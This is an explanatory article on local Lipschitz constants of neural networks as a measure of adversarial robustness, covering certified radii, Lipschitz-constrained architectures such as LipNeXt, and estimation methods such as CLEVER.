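# Local Lipschitz sensitivity of neural networks as a measure of robustness

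## What is a local Lipschitz constant?

A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant 3, moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most three times that distance. For a neural network, the constant limits how much a small change to an input, such as a slight alteration of an image, can change the output. A local Lipschitz constant is the same limit for inputs near one given input, and it can be far smaller than the limit for all inputs.

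A trained neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. An image classifier takes the brightness values of the pixels and returns a raw score for each class, called a logit, which a further step turns into a probability. The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and the margin is the gap between that logit and the second highest. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, replaces each token with a vector called its embedding, and returns a logit for each possible next token. Tokens are discrete, so researchers who study small changes to a language model's input apply them to the embeddings.

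Interest in the sensitivity of neural networks grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. They found such a change for every image they tried, and it was hard to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel, tailored to each network, made three small networks misclassify every test image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel made the same networks misclassify fewer than 3% of the images. A network can therefore cope well with noise and still have a direction in which its output changes very fast. A Lipschitz constant measures the rate of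 change in the fastest direction.

### Norms and the global constant

Inputs and outputs are lists of numbers, so measuring distance requires a norm, which is a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. Three norms are in common use. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the changes. The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. As *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes, an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit changes every pixel a little, while an attacker with an ℓ1 limit changes few pixels, in the extreme case only one. An ℓ2 limit leads to changes that spread over the image but still concentrate in places.

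Once the norms are fixed, the global Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. Put differently, L is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance that any pair can produce. The norm on the left may differ from the norm on the right, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the field, give a definition that allows for this. Some functions have no global constant at all: x² gets steeper without limit, though on any bounded stretch its steepness is finite.

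A network with one input and two hidden units makes the definition concrete:

f(x) = 3 ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For x above 0, only the first unit is active and f(x) = 3x. For x below 0, only the second is active and f(x) = x. The graph therefore has slope 1 to the left of zero and slope 3 to the right. Two positive inputs always give a ratio of 3, two negative inputs always give 1, and a pair on opposite sides of zero gives a ratio in between (−1 and 1 give 2). No pair gives a ratio above 3, so the global constant is 3.

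### The constant on a ball

The figure of 3 describes a part of the function that is far from an input such as x = −2. The local Lipschitz constant considers only pairs in which both inputs lie within distance r of a given input. These inputs form a ball of radius r, whose shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses an ℓ2 ball, which is round, and *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) uses an ℓ∞ ball, which is a cube.

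In one dimension, a ball is an interval. The ball around x = −2 with radius 1 runs from −3 to −1, where the example network is a straight line with slope 1, so the local constant is 1. With radius 3, the ball runs from −5 to 1 and includes the bend. The pair 0 and 1 has a ratio of 3, so the local constant is 3. Both points in a pair can lie anywhere in the ball. If one of them had to be the centre, the largest ratio at radius 3 would be only 5/3, from f(−2) = −2 and f(1) = 3.

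Hein and Andriushchenko explain why the local version suits classifiers. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, one for each class, with sharp transitions between them. Those transitions would determine its global constant, however flat the function was around the inputs that matter. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer, local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than bounds from global constants.

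### Why the largest gradient gives the constant

Checking every pair of inputs in a ball is impossible, but there is a shorter method that uses the gradient. The gradient of a function with a single output is the vector of its slopes, one for each input coordinate, and the gradient norm at a point is the length of that vector. Where the gradient varies continuously, the local Lipschitz constant on a ball equals the largest gradient norm inside it.

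The local Lipschitz constant cannot be larger than the largest gradient norm in the ball. Along a straight line between any two inputs in the ball, the total change in the output is the sum (strictly, the integral) of the changes over small steps. Each small change is at most the gradient norm at that point times the length of the step, so the total is at most the largest gradient norm times the distance between the two inputs. Hein and Andriushchenko base their robustness guarantee on this calculation. The constant also cannot be smaller, because a tiny step in the steepest direction from the point with the largest gradient norm changes the output by almost exactly that norm times the length of the step, and both ends of the step are inputs in the ball.

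Luo and colleagues state the equality for convex sets because the straight line has to stay inside the region. On a region made of two separate pieces, a function could be 0 on one piece and 1 on the other. Its gradient would be zero everywhere, but its Lipschitz constant would be positive. Balls are convex, so they avoid this problem.

The steepest direction depends on the norm used to measure the input change. Suppose an attacker may make any change of size at most ε. If the limit is on the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker changes the output most by moving every coordinate by ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. The output then changes by ε times the sum of the slopes' magnitudes, which is the gradient's ℓ1 norm. If the limit is on the ℓ1 norm, the attacker does best to change only the coordinate with the steepest slope, and the output changes by ε times the gradient's ℓ∞ norm. Weng,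 Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general rule that the gradient is measured in the dual of the input norm, so ℓp for the input goes with ℓq for the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The difference is large when there are many inputs. Suppose the example network's x is the sum of 100 inputs and stays below zero throughout the ball, so that all 100 slopes equal 1.

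| Norm on the input change | Dual norm on the gradient | Local constant with 100 slopes of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of changes) | ℓ∞ (steepest slope) | 1 |
| ℓ2 (straight-line length) | ℓ2 | 10 |
| ℓ∞ (largest change) | ℓ1 (sum of slopes) | 100 |

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the ℓ∞ case to explain adversarial examples. They argued that even a linear function is vulnerable if it has enough inputs, in response to Szegedy and colleagues' earlier description of what networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". With n weights of average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ change of size ε moves each input by at most ε but can move the output by εmn, which grows with n. They then took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, had labelled correctly, and shifted each pixel value by 0.007 according to the sign of a gradient. This changed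 the label, although the shift corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image encoding.

A network with several outputs has one gradient per output, and together these gradients form the Jacobian matrix. The relevant norm is then the operator norm, the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any input change. When both norms are ℓ2, this is the matrix's largest singular value, as Abuduweili and Liu (2024) note in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*. Their theorem correctly takes the maximum over all inputs, but they drop that maximum when they estimate the constant from the Jacobian's singular value. On the example network, the estimate would be 1 at x = −2 and 3 at x = 2.

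*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* derives the result from the mean value theorem, which holds only for functions with one output. For such a function, the slope at some point between two inputs exactly accounts for the whole change in output. With several outputs, there may be no such point. For example, a function that traces out a circle returns to its starting point, so its total change is zero, but its speed is never zero. The result still holds for several outputs, because it can be proved by adding up the changes along the line between the inputs.

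As the radius shrinks towards zero, the local constant approaches the gradient norm at the centre, provided the gradient is continuous there. At a fixed radius, the two can differ. In the example network, the gradient norm at x = −0.01 is 1, but the local constant is 3 for every radius above 0.01. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that in convolutional networks (a standard design for images) with randomly drawn weights, the gradient probably changes little within a ball.

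### Networks with kinks

So far we have assumed a continuous gradient, which ReLU networks lack. The example network has slope 1 just to the left of x = 0, slope 3 just to the right, and no slope at x = 0.

By Rademacher's theorem, such points form a set of measure zero for any Lipschitz function, so an input picked uniformly at random from a ball has probability zero of landing on a kink. In 1975, the mathematician Frank Clarke introduced a substitute for the gradient at kinks. It consists of every limit the gradient can reach as one approaches the kink through points that have gradients, plus everything between those limits. At x = 0 the limits are 1 and 3, so Clarke's generalised gradient is the whole interval from 1 to 3.

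Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that in this setting too, the local constant over an open set (one that excludes its own boundary) equals the largest norm among the generalised Jacobians in that set. This holds for any choice of norms and any number of outputs. The equality can fail if the set includes its boundary. On the closed interval from −4 to 0, the example network is a straight line with constant 1, but the generalised gradient at the endpoint 0 includes 3.

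The filled-in values never affect the maximum. A norm is a convex function, so its maximum over a filled-in set occurs at one of the corners, which are Jacobians from nearby points without kinks (*LipBaB*, 2021). Only finitely many Jacobians need to be considered, because all inputs with the same pattern of active and inactive ReLUs share one Jacobian (*MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, 2024). The example network has one pattern on each side of zero, so it has two slopes. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and searching through all of them soon becomes impractical as n grows.

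Software can still compute the wrong slope at a kink. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, computes gradients with the chain rule and takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0. Jordan and Dimakis point out that it therefore gives the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) a slope of 2 at zero, although the function equals x. It would give the example network a slope of 0 there, although every slope nearby is 1 or 3. Jordan and Dimakis also proved that for almost every ReLU network the chain rule can return only members of the generalised Jacobian. The example is an exception because its two kinks coincide. If one of them shifted slightly, there would be a short stretch where both units are on, with slope 4, or where both are off, with slope 0.

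### Four choices behind every number

Two research groups can report very different sensitivities for the same network at the same input, because the figure depends on which output, norm and radius they choose and whether they take the worst case or an average.

A classifier's prediction depends only on the differences between its logits, so the local constants of individual logits can be misleading. For example, suppose a classifier has two logits, 100x + f(x) and 100x, where f is the example network. Around x = −2 with radius 1, their local constants are 101 and 100, but their difference, f(x), has a local constant of only 1. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore work with differences between logits. The constant of such a difference is also used to calculate a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change.

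The constant changes again if the network's output is measured as a probability. With two classes, the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, converts the difference between the logits into a probability. Luo and colleagues show that its slope never exceeds 1/4, where an earlier paper had given 1. The slope falls towards zero as the network becomes more confident. At x = −2 the gradient norm of the probability is about 0.1, and at x = −10 it is about 0.00005, while the gradient norm of the logit difference is 1 at both points. A low sensitivity in probabilities may therefore reflect only a confident prediction.

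In the table above, changing only the norm raised the constant from 1 to 100. The constant also depends on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, the same classifier has a constant 255 times smaller. Embeddings have no natural unit, so a language model with embeddings twice as long but otherwise identical behaviour would have gradients half as large.

The local constant never decreases as the radius grows. In the example, it is 1 for radii up to 2 and 3 for larger radii. The value of 1 is correct if an attacker cannot move the input past the bend, but otherwise it understates the sensitivity by a factor of three.

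A network's average sensitivity over a region can be much lower than its local Lipschitz constant, which measures the maximum. On the interval from −5 to 1, the example network has slope 1 over five sixths of the length and slope 3 over the rest, so its average gradient norm is 4/3, while its local constant is 3. The gap can be larger when averaging over directions. In the network with 100 inputs, shifting each input by ε with a random sign typically changes the output by about 10ε, because most of the shifts cancel, whereas the worst choice of signs changes it by 100ε. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this effect in practice when they trained a digit classifier on images with random noise. It still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained without noise, while training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

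## How does a local constant limit what an attacker can do?

To change a prediction, an attacker has to close the gap between the winning logit and one of its rivals. A local Lipschitz constant limits how fast that gap can close as the input moves. The attacker must therefore move the input by at least the gap divided by the constant, whatever method they use. Hein and Andriushchenko presented their 2017 result as the first formal guarantee of this kind for individual inputs.

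### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose a two-class network assigns an input x to class c with margin m, where the margin is the logit of c minus the other logit. Let L be the local Lipschitz constant of the margin, as a function of the input, on the ball of radius r around x.

The attacker adds a change δ. If δ is no larger than r, the altered input is still in the ball, and the definition of L applies to it. The margin has fallen by at most L‖δ‖, so it is still at least m − L‖δ‖. That number is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than m/L, and while it is positive, class c stays ahead. The prediction therefore cannot change within a distance of

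min(r, m/L).

The limit at r is necessary because L describes only the ball. Outside it, the function may be much steeper.

With more than two classes, the attacker needs only one other class to overtake c, and each has its own gap and its own constant. Hein and Andriushchenko divide each gap by the matching constant and take the smallest result. The runner-up does not always determine this radius. Suppose c leads one class by 2 with a constant of 1, and another by 3 with a constant of 3. The first class cannot overtake c within a distance of 2, but the second might do so at a distance of 1.

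Hein and Andriushchenko proved their theorem for networks with continuous gradients. The argument above uses only the definition of L, so it also holds for ReLU networks. It covers every change within the radius, including those caused by random noise or a sensor fault. For a linear classifier, the certified radius exactly equals the distance to the decision boundary, where two classes tie.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of work on networks with known constants, notes that a classifier that is confidently wrong about an input stays wrong throughout the certified ball.

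### Choosing the ball

The example network from the previous section, f(x) = 3 ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), becomes a classifier if the sign of f(x) decides the class. The margin is then |f(x)|. At x = −2, f(x) = −2, so the margin is 2. The decision boundary is at x = 0, which is also a distance of 2 from x = −2.

| Inputs that L covers | L | m/L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
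| Ball of radius 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ball of radius 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ball of radius 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The global constant certifies only a third of the true distance, because it is set by a steep stretch on the other side of the boundary. The ball of radius 1 avoids that stretch but cannot certify a distance greater than 1. The ball of radius 2 gives the exact distance. The ball of radius 3 includes the steep stretch, so the certificate drops back to the global value.

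As r grows, the limit at r rises, while m/L can only stay the same or fall. The best radius is where the two cross, which Hein and Andriushchenko find by binary search. In their experiments, the local constant improved certificates more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, than on the handwritten digits of MNIST. For a plain network, certificates from the global constant averaged 22% of the size of the local ones on CIFAR-10 and 69% on MNIST.

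Even the best choice of ball can certify a radius smaller than the true distance to the boundary. Suppose the class depends on whether f is above 1 instead of above 0. The boundary moves to x = 1/3, which is 2.33 away from x = −2, and the margin becomes 3. A ball of radius 2 certifies 2. Any larger ball includes the steep stretch, which raises L to 3 and lowers the certified radius to 1, so no choice of r certifies the last 0.33.

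### One constant for all the logits

A single constant L for the whole vector of logits is often easier to bound than a separate constant for each pair of classes. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved the certificate for this case. With the ℓ2 norm on inputs and outputs, the certified radius becomes m/(√2 · L).

The factor √2 arises because two logits can move at once. An input change δ moves the logit vector by at most L‖δ‖. The gap between the winning logit and a rival shrinks most when the winning logit falls by L‖δ‖/√2 and the rival rises by the same amount. By Pythagoras' theorem, these two movements have a combined length of L‖δ‖, but they shrink the gap by √2 · L‖δ‖.

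Other norms on the logits give other factors. With the ℓ∞ norm, each logit can change by up to L‖δ‖, so the factor is 2. With the ℓ1 norm, the absolute changes in the two logits add up to at most L‖δ‖, so the factor is 1. Brau and colleagues give the general factor as 2^(1/q), where ℓq is the dual of the norm on the logits.

The real loss can be far greater than a factor of √2 when logits rise and fall together. The previous section described a classifier with the logits 100x + f(x) and 100x. At x = −2, on a ball of radius 2, the whole vector has a constant of about 142, so the certified radius is about 0.01. The difference between the logits has a constant of 1, which certifies the full distance of 2. Tsuzuku and colleagues reduce this loss with a second version of their certificate, which they use in their experiments. It bounds the constant of the layers before the last one and multiplies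 that bound by the distance between the two classes' last-layer weights, so weights that the classes share cancel.

### Why the constant alone cannot rank models

Halving every logit of a network changes no prediction, because the highest logit stays the highest. This also holds for altered inputs, so the same attacks succeed. But halving the logits also halves the local constant L, and dividing them by a million would divide L by a million. The margin m shrinks by the same factor, so m/L does not change.

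Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) write in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that a low constant indicates low sensitivity, "which is equivalent to high robustness". The rescaled network is a counterexample. The claim is less misleading within their own method, which minimises the constant together with a loss that rewards fitting the data, so the network cannot shrink its outputs without increasing that loss. But a lower constant does not show that one of two separately trained networks is more robust than the other.

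A large margin alone doesn't ensure robustness either. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. A ResNet-56, an ordinary convolutional network, has a margin of 10.2, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 removes it. The margin therefore falls by an average of about 146 per unit of distance, so its local constant must be at least that large. The second network is built to have a constant of at most 1 and certifies a radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. An attacker must change the image more than three times as much to fool the second network, even though its margin is thirty times smaller.

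The ratio m/L is a distance in input space, so researchers can compare it between models that use the same inputs, units and norm. They usually have only an upper bound on L, so a difference in certified radius can come from the tightness of the bounds as well as from the networks.

### What a large bound leaves open

An upper bound that is too high makes the certified radius too small, but the certificate is still valid. A small certified radius is therefore no proof that an adversarial example is nearby. Tsuzuku and colleagues set out the relation as a chain:

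margin / upper bound ≤ margin / global constant ≤ margin / local constant ≤ smallest adversarial change

The last step assumes a ball large enough to contain that smallest change. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the size of each gap for a small image classifier with ordinary training. The second quantity was 39.9 times the first, the third was 1.13 times the second, and the fourth was 1.82 times the third. The product of these factors is about 82. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the DeepFool attack needed a median change of 0.97. Most of the shortfall came from the loose upper bound. The factors are approximate, because the true constants were estimated by searching for steep gradients and DeepFool does not always find the smallest change.

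The factor of 1.82 would remain even if the local constant were known exactly, because the steepest point in the ball may lie on the far side of the input from the boundary. The attacker's path may also cross gentler stretches before it reaches a steep one. In a network trained on adversarial examples, this factor was above 2.4, so the local constant understated that network's resistance by even more.

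Proving that a network is vulnerable at some distance requires finding an adversarial example there. For each network, Hein and Andriushchenko report the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful change they could find. The true distance to the decision boundary lies between the two.

Underestimating L is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the program then certifies a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that a formal check uncovered in the reference code of GloRo, a method for training and certifying networks. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share of the images had adversarial examples within that distance.

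### Networks built to have a small constant

Since most of the shortfall comes from loose bounds, one remedy is to design a network whose constant is known from the start. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the network does too. The certified radius is then m/√2, which can be calculated from a single run of the network.

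Multiplying the constants of ordinary layers often gives a bound on the network's constant that is far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they return every input unchanged and have a constant of 1. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector, so no layer stretches one direction more than another.

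Brau and colleagues group the designs by how they enforce the limit. Some add a training penalty that moves each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, but the matrix ends up only close to orthogonal, so the limit is not strict. Others calculate the weights with a formula that gives a valid matrix for any parameter values. A third group changes the training algorithm so that each update keeps the matrix orthogonal.

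A layer can also meet the limit without an orthogonal matrix. In *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) designed a layer that moves its input a step downhill on a convex, bowl-shaped function. If the step is not too long, two inputs never end up further apart than they started. With one input and a weight of 1, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Its slope is 1 below zero and −1 above it, so its constant is exactly 1.

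A small constant helps little if the margins are small too. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore train the network to have both a small constant and large margins. During training, they add √2 · c · L to the logit of every wrong class, where c is the radius they want to certify. The loss is low only if the correct class leads by more than that amount. Multiplying all logits by ten does not help, because L grows tenfold too. On the small classifier described above, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02.

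The method can reduce accuracy. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if c is very large, the best solution is a constant function, which no attack can change because it ignores its input. When they trained a 16-layer network on photographs of house numbers, the method lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.3% to 96.4%, and the network certified more than half of the test images at a radius of 0.029. A modified network reached a median radius of 0.08, but its accuracy was only 86%. The first network also classified 55% of the images correctly under attacks of length 0.5, well beyond its certified radii, compared with 21% for an ordinary network. However, the attack made only one attempt per image, and a more thorough one might have succeeded more often.

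Randomised smoothing controls the constant without redesigning the network. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote among the predictions. Brau and colleagues explain that the resulting vote shares, after a fixed transformation, have a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This holds for any underlying network. But sampling gives only an estimate of the vote shares, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) point out in *LipNeXt* that smoothing also takes thousands of runs per image, whereas their own design needs one.

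### What these networks certify today

Designs are usually scored by certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Brau and colleagues do not rank the designs in their review, but they cover LipNeXt, which has some of the highest published scores. LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and replaces convolutions with one-position shifts of the image features. Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if it shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, with no other effect.

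The table gives their results in per cent for ℓ2 changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The networks have 256 million parameters, or 512 million when the training data included images from a generative model.

| Test set | Generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
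|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

These radii are small. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, so a change of length 36/255 spread evenly across them alters each by about two thirds of a brightness step, on a scale of 255 steps. A change of length 108/255 alters each by about two steps.

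On the full ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained networks with up to 2 billion parameters. The best one for a radius of 36/255 classifies 57.0% of images correctly and certifies 41.2%. A separate network, trained for a radius of 1, classifies 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4%. Certifying the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points, and unconstrained classifiers have long exceeded 80% on this test. Even a radius of 1 is modest. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet by shifting every value by a single brightness step, which is a change of length 1.5 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

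The same trade-off appears between designs. AOL, an older type of network, certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255, more than LipNeXt trained without generated images, but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%. Pauli and colleagues also observe that networks generally fit the data less well as the limit on the constant tightens.

Larger networks help, but not always. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images reversed it. On ImageNet, they report a gain of 3 points over earlier work at 36/255. However, their comparison includes an earlier network, BRONet, which reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and generated training images.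 LipNeXt beat BRONet by half a point without the extra images. At a radius of 1, the improvement is larger, from 14.2% to 22.4%.

All these results come from image classifiers. Transformers, the type of network used for language models, are built on attention, which in its standard form has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that anyone has certified at comparable radii.

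## How is the constant estimated from gradients and samples?

Few networks come with a known constant, so researchers usually have to estimate it. The method that takes the least computation is to measure slopes inside the ball and keep the steepest. The true constant is at least as large as this slope, but it may be much larger if the search missed a steeper place. The result is a lower bound on the constant, so it cannot certify a radius.

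### Slopes at a single input

The simplest estimate is the gradient norm at the input. Computing it takes one forward pass, which runs the network from input to output, and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from output to input. The backward pass gives the slope of one output, such as the margin, with respect to every input coordinate. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, note that the amount of computation is proportional to the number of operations in the network.

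Computing the full Jacobian of the logits takes one backward pass per output. Power iteration finds the Jacobian's largest singular value, which is the steepest slope when both norms are ℓ2, without computing the whole matrix. It starts with a random unit vector v. Multiplying the Jacobian J by v gives the rate at which the outputs change when the input moves along v, and takes roughly as much compute as a forward pass. Multiplying the result by the transpose of J takes one backward pass and gives a new vector, which the algorithm rescales to length 1 before repeating both steps.

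Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. Suppose J triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and v starts halfway between the two coordinate axes. The estimate ‖Jv‖ is 2.236 at first, 2.984 after one round and 2.9998 after two. It never exceeds the true value of 3, because v always has length 1.

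Scaman and Virmaux found a convenient way to run power iteration with standard deep-learning software. For a linear layer with matrix M and no bias, the gradient of ½‖Mv‖² with respect to v is MᵀMv, the product computed in each round of power iteration. The method works even for convolutions whose matrices are too large to write out. A whole network is not linear, so power iteration has to use its linear approximation at a chosen input, and the result applies only to that input.

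### Searching the ball

The most direct search draws random pairs of points from the ball, divides the output distance by the input distance for each pair, and keeps the largest ratio. It needs two forward passes per pair and no gradients. When the input has many dimensions, the search greatly underestimates the constant, because a random pair rarely lines up with the steepest direction. For a linear function of d dimensions, a random pair typically gives about 1/√d of the ℓ2 constant. That is 1/28 for an MNIST image (784 dimensions) and 1/388 for an ImageNet photograph (150,528 dimensions). Even the best of a million pairs would reach less than a fifth of the constant on MNIST and little more than 1% on ImageNet.

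Weng and colleagues tested a 1996 method by Wood and Zhang that extrapolates from such ratios. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it implied that an attacker would have to move an image by at least 2.50 on average to get it classified as a randomly chosen class, but an attack by Carlini and Wagner did this with only 0.37.

Gradient ascent improves an existing pair of inputs instead of drawing a new one. It computes how the ratio changes when either input moves, shifts both inputs in the direction that raises the ratio, and moves any input that has left the ball back to its edge. Each step takes two forward and two backward passes. For the example network f(x) = 3 ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the pair −1 and 1 has a ratio of 2. Moving the left input to zero raises the ratio to 3, the true constant.

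The search can also get stuck if both inputs start below zero, because the ratio is 1 there and small moves do not change it. In the ball of radius 3 around x = −2, this happens to 25 of every 36 random pairs. Researchers can reduce the risk by restarting the search, since ten separate starts would all get stuck less than 3% of the time.

Another option is to maximise the gradient norm directly by gradient ascent. Luo and colleagues do this with Adam, a standard optimiser, for functions that have second derivatives. Scaman and Virmaux point out that this fails for ReLU networks, because a ReLU network's gradient is constant on each linear piece, so its norm doesn't show which way to move.

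Scaman and Virmaux therefore tried two other searches for the global constant. One measured the gradient norm at every point in the dataset. The other was simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum. They checked both on networks with only two inputs, where a grid search comes close to the true constant. For a ten-layer network, the grid search found 17.1, the data points gave 10.0 and annealing gave 5.8. Both searches greatly underestimated the constant even in two dimensions, and grid search is impractical beyond about five.

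Jordan and Dimakis measured the error of a simpler method, which takes the largest gradient norm among randomly chosen points. They used networks small enough for an exact but slow calculation of the local constant. On networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, the largest sampled gradient norm was on average 42% too low, and on synthetic data it was 33% too low. An estimate 42% too low would give a radius about 1.7 times as large as the true constant supports. They also found that the errors of the methods they compared grew during training, so a change in an estimate between two stages of training may partly reflect a change in its error.

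The same problem affects work on language models. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies language models with heavily compressed weights, uses sampled gradient norms as a lower bound and acknowledges that they describe only specific points. It also states that the average gradient norm is often a more practical estimate of the constant. However, the average cannot exceed the sample's largest value, so it is usually even further below the constant.

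### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues tried to estimate how far the largest sampled gradient falls short of the true maximum. Their 2018 method, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Suppose gradient norms in a ball are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and we sample them in batches of 100. The largest value in a batch is 9.90 on average. The probability that it is below y is (y/10)¹⁰⁰, which is close to exp(−10(10 − y)) when y is near 10. Fitting a curve of this shape to many batch maxima gives an upper endpoint of about 10, although no sample reached that value.

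CLEVER applies this idea to an input x, its predicted class and one rival class:

1. Let g be the logit of the predicted class minus that of the rival.
2. Draw 1,024 inputs uniformly from a ball of radius R around x, compute the gradient norm of g at each one, using the dual norm, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood. In this distribution, the probability that a maximum is at most y is exp(−((a − y)/b)ᵏ) for y below a, and 1 for y at or above a. The end point is a, while b sets the spread and k the shape.
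5. Use a as the estimate of the local constant. The CLEVER score is the smaller of g(x)/a and R.

The score is computed like the certified radius min(r, m/L), but with an estimate in place of L. Weng and colleagues compute a score for each rival class and take the lowest, to cover attacks towards any class.

Weng and colleagues justify the curve with the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the maxima of ever larger batches, suitably rescaled, converge to a limiting distribution, it must belong to one of three families. They choose the reverse Weibull family because it is bounded above, as the gradient norms are. But ReLU networks do not strictly meet the theorem's condition. Weng and colleagues show that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. The maxima of very large batches would then all equal the highest value, leaving no curve to fit.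 Real networks have so many linear pieces that the curve may still be a good approximation.

The curve passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for at least 93% of the images on every network. The test was lenient, because Weng and colleagues had fitted the curve to the same maxima that they used to test it. It also checks only the sampled gradients, so it cannot detect a steep region that no sample reached.

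The full procedure takes 512,000 forward and backward passes for each image and rival class. On a single graphics card of the time, one batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, two ImageNet classifiers. At that rate, 500 batches would take 24 and 74 minutes, respectively. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar scores.

They compared the scores with successful attacks on 11 image classifiers. A correct lower bound cannot exceed the distance at which an attack succeeds. The table gives average ℓ2 results for the three ImageNet classifiers, with randomly chosen target classes.

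| Network | CLEVER score | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Images with a score above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2% |

The average score was below the average attack distance, but for nearly a quarter of the images on Inception-v3, the score was higher than the distance of a successful attack. Weng and colleagues note that these differences were fairly small, but they were larger on some smaller networks. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.60, while the attack succeeded at a distance of 0.26.

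Jordan and Dimakis later compared CLEVER's estimates of the local constant with exact values. On average, CLEVER was 37% too low for the networks trained on ones and sevens and 28% too high for those trained on synthetic data, so its estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. For ones and sevens, CLEVER was only slightly more accurate than the largest sampled gradient and took about 60 times as long.

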